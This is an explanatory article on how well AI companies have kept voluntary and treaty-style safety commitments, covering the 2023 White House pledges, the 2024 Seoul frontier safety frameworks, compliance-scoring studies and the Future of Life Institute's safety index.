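# Compliance with voluntary and treaty commitments on AI safety

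## What counts as keeping a safety commitment

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies and governments to find out how dangerous advanced AI systems are and to keep the danger within limits. Most date from 2023 or later. In July 2023, seven American companies made a set of promises to the White House. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a larger, international group promised to publish rules for handling severe risks, and twelve companies later published them. Governments have also signed declarations with one another. Most of these commitments are voluntary, meaning they carry no legal penalty of their own if the signatory breaks them.

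Asking whether a safety commitment works combines two questions: whether the signatory did what it promised, and whether the promise changed anything. A company can fully comply without changing anything, or fall well short and still do some good.

### What the companies promise

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable of its time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in mid-2023 but is far from one now. The worry is that a new frontier model will have a dangerous ability that no one has prepared for.

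Developers have mostly responded with if-then commitments, which require set safeguards if a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer whose author helped to develop the idea, gives the example of a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic power. Once a model can do that, its developer may offer it to users only in a form from which even a determined person would reliably fail to get the coaching. The developer must also store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to reach them. It should not release or even keep the model until it can do both. This last requirement is a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing models when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy,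 first published in September 2023, follows this if-then pattern.

When a developer commits to adding safeguards if its model crosses a danger threshold, compliance depends heavily on how it tests for that threshold. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would have novices build and release the weapon. Developers instead use easier tests, such as question sets in chemistry and biology, and take a poor score as evidence that the model is some way below the threshold. A careful developer also leaves a margin and acts when the model appears close to the threshold. But a developer that tests badly may never discover that its model has crossed the threshold, in which case the commitment, as written, will never require it to add the safeguards.

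### From company policy to treaty

The commitments differ in legal force. Safety frameworks have the least. A safety framework is a document in which a company publishes how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. The company also interprets the framework and can change it.

A pledge to a government is a little firmer, because the company has made a promise to someone else and cannot change the text alone, but it still faces no fine for breaking it. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the 2023 White House commitments or to tell the public what the companies had done to meet them.

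The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Signing it is one way for a developer to show that it meets its obligations under the EU's AI Act, which are binding whether or not it signs. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks.

California's SB 53, a statute in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, though what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

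A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and the states that ratify it must perform it in good faith. It has the highest formal rank of the five, but usually no court can hold a state to account for a breach, so a minor statute that carries a fine may constrain behavior more. A formal agreement between governments can also have influence without being a treaty. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which contained human rights provisions for Eastern Europe, was by its own terms not legally binding, but *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) counts human rights agreements of this sort among the catalysts of the revolutions there in the 1980s.

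### Compliance, effect and depth

Compliance is how closely a signatory's actions match its promise. Effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the promise. Chayes and Chayes illustrate the distinction with the international whaling convention. Its members complied fully with the catch quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

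The third concept needed is depth, which is how far a promise requires a signatory to depart from what it would have done anyway. A hypothetical example shows how the three are related. Suppose a harm stands at 100 units a year. Company A promises to cut it by 5% and does so. Company B promises to cut it by 50% but cuts it by only 20%, which is 40% of what it promised.

| | Company A | Company B |
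|---|---|---|
| Level of harm promised | 95 | 50 |
| Level of harm reached | 95 | 80 |
| Compliance | 100% | 40% |
| Depth, if harm would have stayed at 100 | 5 | 50 |
| Effect, if harm would have stayed at 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Depth, if harm would have fallen to 95 anyway | 0 | 45 |
| Effect, if harm would have fallen to 95 anyway | 0 | 15 |

A scores much higher than B on compliance, but B prevents more harm. If harm would otherwise have stayed constant, B prevented four times as much as A. If harm would have fallen to 95 anyway, A's full compliance prevented none.

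In symbols, let H₀ be the harm without the promise, Hₚ the level promised and Hₐ the level reached. Depth is H₀ − Hₚ and effect is H₀ − Hₐ. When compliance is perfect, Hₐ equals Hₚ, and the effect is exactly the depth. So a perfect score tells an observer nothing about how much good the promise did until somebody works out how deep it was. (The sum also leaves out leakage, the movement of risky activity from signatories who comply to actors who do not.)

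Nobody can observe H₀. The political scientists who made depth central to the study of compliance proposed estimating it from either the state of affairs at signing or the earlier trend carried forward, and they called both methods crude. Both are cruder still for AI companies, because their safety practices were only a few years old when they signed and were changing fast.

### Do high compliance rates mean much?

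Scholars disagreed about what counts as compliance before there were any AI commitments. Chayes and Chayes cautioned that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general. There is no clear way, for example, to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They proposed instead, as a working assumption, that states tend to comply. Governments follow rules by default because they don't have the staff to reassess the advantages and disadvantages of each one. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials feel bound by what they have signed.

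On this view, states seldom break their commitments out of defiance. More often the terms are vague, the state lacks the means to comply, or the change takes time. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half its members had met its requirement to report their consumption in full. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Assistance and clearer rules are therefore better remedies than punishment. A treaty can also work without perfect compliance, just as American roads still function although police tolerate drivers going perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit.

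Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that the compliance record was good but the lesson drawn from it was wrong. They imagined a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has slashed rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has missed that the orchestra switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and most choose ones they can comply with.

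They supported this with a model in which two countries each start with a 100% tariff and agree to lower it. If one cheats, the other returns to high tariffs for a while. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threatened punishment has to grow too. A 5% cut needs a threat of retaliation lasting two periods, and even a threat of permanent retaliation can support a cut of no more than about 37%. These figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the general result does not: when each side is tempted to cheat, deeper promises need more enforcement.

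Downs and colleagues' historical evidence for a link between enforcement and depth is suggestive but not decisive. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 let the number of multiple-warhead missiles rise by 40%, much as both superpowers had planned. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s required far more, and Japan broke it systematically and often in secret. But Downs and colleagues admit that some deep agreements have little enforcement, and that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Strongly enforced treaties are also rare, which makes the link hard to test directly.

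The two camps agree on more of the facts than their argument suggests. Chayes and Chayes conceded in a footnote that compliance is only a first approximation to effectiveness. Which camp's model fits a commitment depends mainly on how much a signatory stands to gain by cheating. A promise to publish test results is easy to keep, and a company that falls short may well need only a clearer template. But a company that honours a pledge to pause development loses the market to its rivals, and the pessimists' model was built for promises of that kind.

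### Who signs

High compliance rates can mean little even when the promises are not shallow, because those who sign may be those who would have behaved well anyway. This is known as the selection effect. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) compares it to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, comparing the two groups afterwards doesn't show whether the drug works.

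Von Stein studied a clause of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty under which members give up restrictions on current international payments. Signatories restrict payments much less than other members do. But the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the roughly four years before they signed, partly because the Fund discouraged countries from signing until they had lifted their restrictions. Beth Simmons had earlier estimated the treaty's effect at up to 27 percentage points. After correcting for selection, von Stein estimated it at 13 points and concluded that the commitment itself had little effect.

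Simmons and Hopkins (2005) disputed this in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A costly promise ought to attract mainly those who mean to keep it, and because they have staked their reputations, they will try harder than others to resist the temptation to break it. A country that improves its conduct before signing may be doing so because of the treaty, in which case the early improvement should count as an effect of the treaty. They also reran von Stein's model with and without the correction for selection. For countries that had recently imposed restrictions, the correction lowered the estimate only from about 14 points to about 10. Most of the gap between 27 and 13 came from other modelling choices. Selection is a real problem, but finding it does not show that a promise had no effect.

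It is also unclear whether the AI pledges changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed the White House commitments early tended to score better on them than companies that signed late. The pledge may have had more effect on early signers, or companies with big safety teams may sign earlier or publish more. The scores cannot show which explanation is right, which is one reason Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose what they did differently because of the commitment.

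### Failing without an open breach

Besides outright violation, which is the easiest failure to spot, a safety commitment can fail in four ways that leave the signatory technically compliant.

Vague wording is the most common obstacle to judging whether a company has kept a commitment. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks and found that most attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to the decisions that matter most, including whether to pause. Many companies promise to "develop" safeguards without saying which. An outsider can't show that a company broke a promise to consider something, so the company usually decides whether it has complied. Vague wording isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, and precise rules create loopholes too.

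Even a precise promise can require little if its scope is narrow. The July 2023 White House text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under a literal reading, a company that stayed slightly behind the leader had no obligations, however dangerous its models became. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to each signatory's own most advanced model. This brought in companies behind the leader, but any company could still release models slightly weaker than its own best without the commitments applying to them.

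A company can also avoid breaching a commitment by revising it before it applies. An if-then commitment requires nothing until a model reaches the threshold, so a company that sees the threshold coming can rewrite the commitment first. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined twelve revisions of company frameworks and found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document. That share excludes the 173 new commitments added in the same revisions. Where companies published an account of their changes, 64% of material changes were not described clearly enough for a reader to identify them, or 30% if a mention of the general area is enough. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold as AI speeding up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024. The revised text refers only to "historical rates",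 and the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". The exact percentages deserve some caution because language models did much of the coding and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. Companies also have good reasons to revise their commitments in a field this young, but without an itemised list of changes, outsiders struggle to tell whether a revision reflects learning or backsliding.

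Finally, the public may lack the evidence to judge compliance. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit only for what it had disclosed, so a promise kept in private scored zero, the same as a promise ignored. Secrecy is sometimes defensible, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help someone steal them. Verification, in which someone other than the signatory checks whether it is keeping its promise, can address this because an inspector can see information that should not be public. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, found that outside assessments of compliance with company frameworks were still limited, with scarce public information and no standardised external audits. Two months later, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) described self-reporting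 as the only form of accountability behind the White House pledges, the Seoul pledges and the companies' own policies.

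## The 2023 White House commitments

Seven American companies signed the White House commitments on July 21, 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product. All 16 made essentially the same eight promises:

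1. Have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangers (red-teaming), including biological, cyber and societal risks.
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws.
5. Help users to recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance by watermarking them.
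6. Publish what models can do, where they fail and what people should and should not use them for.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments vary widely in how much they require of companies beyond what they would do anyway. Protecting model weights from a determined thief is expensive and gets in the way of researchers' work. But companies already tell the public what new models can do as part of ordinary marketing, and they already develop AI for medicine as a business.

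The pledge set a threshold for which models it covered, at first the industry frontier and from September each signatory's own best model. This threshold applies only where a commitment mentions particular models, so a general promise such as supporting safety research has none. The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), named GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2 among the models that a new model had to surpass to be covered. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this explicit focus on frontier models notable. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), also recognised that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in AI development. This suited a group that now included Palantir, which mostly builds software around other companies' models, but the text didn't specify which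 responsibilities each company had.

### Turning promises into scores

The commitments set no standard by which an outsider could judge whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues created their own test. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, with two to seven indicators per commitment. Judging 16 companies on each indicator produced 480 judgements.

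The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it restricts access to the weights to staff who need it for their jobs. General cloud security did not count, because the evidence had to concern the company's models. The tables in the longer preprint by Wang and colleagues show how strict the scoring could be. OpenAI received two of the three points, for its secure research environments and for an internal tool that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic also received two, but missed the point on access because its policy described access controls without saying that they applied to weights.

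The scorers used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety frameworks, and excluded journalism, leaks and outside analysis. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%, which the paper calls substantial agreement. That seems generous, since two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. The whole team settled the other 117 items by discussion.

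### What the companies scored

The average score was 53.3% in the text of the October 2025 conference paper, 54% in its abstract, and 52% in the August 2025 preprint. The scores below come from the text of the conference paper.

| Signed | Company scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
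| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met 4. Apple had five months between signing and the cut-off, while every other company had at least 15.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but the text of the conference paper gives 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which the scorers gave all three points by default in their detailed table, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models. With those points, the average is 22.9% and 10 companies are at zero. If Palantir is scored zero instead, the average is 17% and 11 companies are at zero. Leaving Palantir out altogether gives about 18%, so the finding hardly depends on how one treats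 it.

Rewards for outsiders who report flaws came next, with an average score of 34% and eight companies at zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk the commitments listed. They were also the only two credited with sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

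Companies scored highest on watermarking and similar measures, averaging 92%, but those that made no audio or image models received all four points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Automatic points can flatter a company that had little to do. Palantir's detailed table contains 14 points, of which seven are automatic and one is for belonging to a government-run consortium that all 16 companies had joined. (The 37% in the list of company scores is 11 out of 30, which leaves out the three points for weights.)

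The overall percentage also counts every indicator equally, regardless of its importance. Seven indicators cover public reporting and three cover the security of model weights. A company that left its model weights unprotected could still score 90%.

### A zero may only mean silence

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and some evidence suggests that companies got no credit for work they did in private. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories for written accounts of their progress. Amazon (2025) replied that it had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, though the scorers had found no evidence of external red-teaming there. Inflection, which had scored zero for weight security, replied that it encrypted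 its weights and let only staff with additional background checks handle them. Both replies date from January 2025, just after the study's cut-off. If they are accurate, at least some of the zeros went to companies that had done relevant work but not published it.

But nobody outside the companies confirmed these accounts. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which rated companies on a separate pledge about elections, explicitly assumed that their written claims were true. Under this method, a company can get a better rating by describing its conduct well.

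A company can also score zero because a commitment barely applied to it. Palantir told the Brennan Center that most of the White House commitments addressed developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, and that developing them was not its business. Its low score for red-teaming is therefore much weaker evidence of danger than the same score would be for a company training frontier models.

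### A point may hide poor conduct

Disclosure can also make a company look more compliant than it is. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although they acknowledge that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something contrary elsewhere.

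The study also gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, based on documents about its o1 model. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review on the first anniversary, cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. The study's rules excluded press reports, so a company could earn full marks by documenting its testing of one model well, even if it had rushed the testing of another.

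The two assessments contradict each other on OpenAI's reward scheme for people who report flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that the scheme excluded problems with the models themselves. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, saying it had expanded the scheme to cover such problems. Stein-Perlman also said that the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

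In his view, most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. This sounds more favorable than the study's average of 53%, but he asked whether a company's conduct could fit the loose wording of a commitment, while the study required published evidence for each part of it. Neither approach can show whether the testing was any good. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained to Transformer that outsiders did not know the results of companies' red-teaming or even exactly what they had tested for.

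### Did signing change anything?

The study's method makes it especially hard to tell what difference the pledge made. The search tool looked for actions "since the beginning of 2023", which was more than six months before any company signed. Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on a task force, and the source cited for it dates from 2019. Counting earlier actions is reasonable if the question is whether a company is doing what it promised, but it means a company could score well without changing anything after it signed.

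The companies' own accounts have the same problem. Google, in the same batch of replies as Amazon, described its commitments as building on work begun in 2014. Under the promise to address society's greatest challenges, it listed its protein-structure and weather-forecasting models, which it might well have built anyway, given its research programme.

The pattern of scores is also inconclusive. The six highest-scoring companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Part of this gap exists because membership itself earned points on two of the 30 indicators, sharing information with other companies and joining a forum that shares information on risks. But those two indicators can account for only about 7 of the 34 percentage points.

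Early signing and Forum membership are also almost impossible to separate, since the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, no better than the weakest of the September group, but a single company is only slight evidence that signing early did little by itself. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already suited the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

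On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories for evidence of compliance, and six replied. The Benton Institute's summary of that review, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, reports more red-teaming and watermarking, but says it was unclear whether the companies would have done these things without the commitments.

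Wang and colleagues recommend three changes to future pledges. Commitments should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They should be tailored to the company or its role in the supply chain, as in a 2024 White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse, which set different obligations for Meta and Microsoft. They should also let the public check what happened, for example through a report six months after signing on what each company did and whether the pledge changed its behaviour.

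Compulsory reports would remove many of the ambiguous zeros. Anthropic already publishes a page that matches its commitments to its actions. The study praises this page but doesn't treat it as proof that the actions were sufficient. Companies would still write the compulsory reports themselves, however, so catching inaccurate ones would require outside inspection.

### After the change of administration

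President Biden, the pledge's sponsor, left office in January 2025. His successor, Donald Trump, rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that the companies' commitments "were not undone". Under its terms, the pledge was to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House text does not specify whose regulations would count, so it is debatable whether a state law such as California's SB 53, which covers some of the same issues, ends any part of the pledge.

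Few companies publicly reaffirmed the commitments. Between the November 2024 election and the inauguration, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Amazon, IBM, OpenAI and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI or working with governments. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article quotes no answer from the other seven. Amazon was clearer eight days after the inauguration, when it replied to the Brennan Center that it was still investing in safety and security in line with the commitments.

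Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that she expected less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the pledge covered. Continued investment could mean either that the pledge had created lasting habits or that it had committed companies to little beyond what they already wanted to do. Lower scores after the pressure eased would have been some evidence that the pressure had mattered, but the study's evidence ends three weeks before Trump took office.

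## The 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On May 21, 2024, ten months after the first White House pledge, 16 companies made a more specific promise to the governments of the UK and South Korea at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, that stated what level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

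Nine of the 16 had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu (now called Z.ai), and the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia joined later. The UK government's web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists only one update that added signatories, on February 7, 2025, three days before the deadline.

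### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) contains eight numbered promises. The first five concern managing risk. A company must assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It must also describe its safeguards, say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and keep investing in its ability to do all this. The other three require the company to assign people and resources to the work, be open about its progress, and explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments and academics play.

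The signatories also reaffirmed a list of "current best practices" that matches the eight White House promises item by item. The new elements were the framework, its deadline and the promise to hold back a model whose risks are intolerable. The last of these, a pause pledge, is by far the most demanding of the three. In the UK government's press release for the summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said that regulation would have to accompany the voluntary commitment.

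The text also gives companies considerable discretion. They choose their own thresholds, and the promises about models cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which leaves much the same loophole as the July 2023 White House text. Companies' approaches to all eight promises "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly. Because the fourth promise includes the commitment to hold back a dangerous model, a company could arguably weaken even that commitment without breaking its word, if it explained why.

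### Who published a framework

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index of these frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the index listed twelve companies with a framework, though xAI's was a draft. In December 2025 it listed the same twelve, and xAI had replaced its draft with a final version.

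| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
| Published a draft by March 2025 and a final version later | xAI |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung |
| Had published nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

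IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document is a framework for severe risks, so *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both companies among eight signatories that broke the promise to publish one. None of the three Chinese signatories had kept that promise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework almost 16 months after the deadline. The definition of frontier AI is a weak excuse, because it limits which models the promises cover, but every signatory promised to publish a framework.

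A publication rate of 12 in 20 is mediocre, but the promise may well have changed what companies did. Three of the twelve frameworks predate the promise and so cannot be a result of it, though Google DeepMind's came out only four days before the summit. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three policies, and seven months later there were twelve. Some of the nine other companies might have written a framework anyway, because the EU was preparing rules and competitors were already publishing. Still, the appearance of so many frameworks around a fixed date is better evidence of an effect than anything in the White House case, where companies could count work done before signing.

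### What the frameworks contain

A published framework can still omit content the company promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original 16 signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. Six of the 16 had no framework for severe risks, so about four of the ten must have published one that the watchdog considered incomplete. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades are one organisation's opinion, but Stelling and colleagues' later findings on the same twelve documents agree with its main complaint that thresholds were vague in every framework.

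METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements each of the twelve frameworks contained in December 2025, but does not grade the frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
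| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The Seoul text required signatories to set risk thresholds and to promise to stop both development and deployment if safeguards could not keep risks below them. Only six of the 20 signatories had all three elements and so met this stricter standard, at least on paper: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

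Even that count may be generous, because METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strong it was. For example, xAI gets credit for thresholds that its framework says it "may utilize". Microsoft's thresholds are qualitative, which the company defends as necessary flexibility while the science is young. The Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds that people could check, and it is hard to check a model against "meaningful uplift" without knowing how much is meaningful. The commitment concerned severe risks from frontier models, but Cohere's framework is mostly about other harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

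### Late and missing safety reports

The best-known dispute over conduct concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Google released the model on March 25, 2025, it described the model as ahead of its rivals by "meaningful margins" but published no report on its safety tests. According to TIME, Google published a short model card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its testing) 22 days later, with only a brief section on safety. Google published the detailed results on April 28, almost five weeks after release. They showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

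In early April, Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already run the safety tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model left that stage. But days earlier it had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. That August, the activist group PauseAI published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by other outside testers.

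Google and the other Seoul signatories agreed to report their models' capabilities publicly, but the text sets no date for doing so. Fortune (2025) made a stronger case against Google from the White House commitments, under which the company had promised a report for every major release more powerful than the state of the art. That promise had no deadline either, so a report published five weeks after the model's release arguably complied with the wording of both pledges. But the delay defeated much of their purpose, since the public had already been using the model for a month.

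Google's delay in naming its outside testers is harder to defend. The eighth Seoul commitment is to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks. In April Google mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming any. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis only in August, in reply to TIME, and confirmed that the UK institute had also had access, but only after the model's public release.

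Testing after release can still uncover problems, but too late to influence the decision to release. The Seoul text does not forbid testing only after release. Companies agreed only to consider results from outside evaluators, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The text defines a home government as that of the country where a company is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. Nothing in the text entitled the British government to test Gemini before release, even though Britain had co-hosted the summit and DeepMind is based in London.

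Other companies were also late with safety reports. OpenAI published one for its Deep Research tool 22 days after the tool's release in February 2025, though it said it had tested the tool rigorously. In late August 2025, TIME reported that xAI had yet to publish one for Grok 4, released in July, and quoted no explanation from the company.

xAI's record also shows how little a company's own account can be worth. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded its framework as substantially implemented, on the strength of the company's survey answers. In the 2026 index, by contrast, reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI did not answer the survey that year, for the first time since the index began, so its side of the story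 is missing.

Even a report published on the day of release may describe tests that came too late. Companies often use new models internally before they sell them, and a model that can do dangerous things can do them there too. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this. The other companies' practices could be better or worse.

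### The AI Safety Index

The broadest assessment of company conduct is the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, gathered public documents, press reports and test results. They also surveyed the companies, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew. Each area's score is the average of the experts' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six area scores.

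| Company | Seoul signatory | Has a framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | yes | yes | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | yes | no | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | no | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | yes | yes | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | no | no | F | F (0.47) |
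| Mistral | yes | no | F | F (0.33) |

No company scored higher than a C+. OpenAI's score was below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the C in the index's results table is correct, although one passage gives the company a C+. The weakest area was existential safety, where the best grade in the table is a D+. Mistral, which signed at Seoul, came last, behind both companies that had never signed.

Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the index penalises open models. Anyone can download Mistral's models and add the safety controls that suit their own use, and the company argued that it is also risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. That objection may be fair for some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral never published the framework it had promised, which an open developer can write as easily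 as a closed one. Meta, which has also long released open models, published one. Z.ai leaves its strategy for the most extreme risks to Chinese government guidance, an approach one reviewer called "complete passivity".

The reviewers followed no fixed weighting of indicators when grading each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it, and it concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, which was also a problem with the White House scores. Grades are also hard to compare across editions. xAI fell from a D to an F between editions, but in that time the institute added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, and a new reviewer joined the panel.

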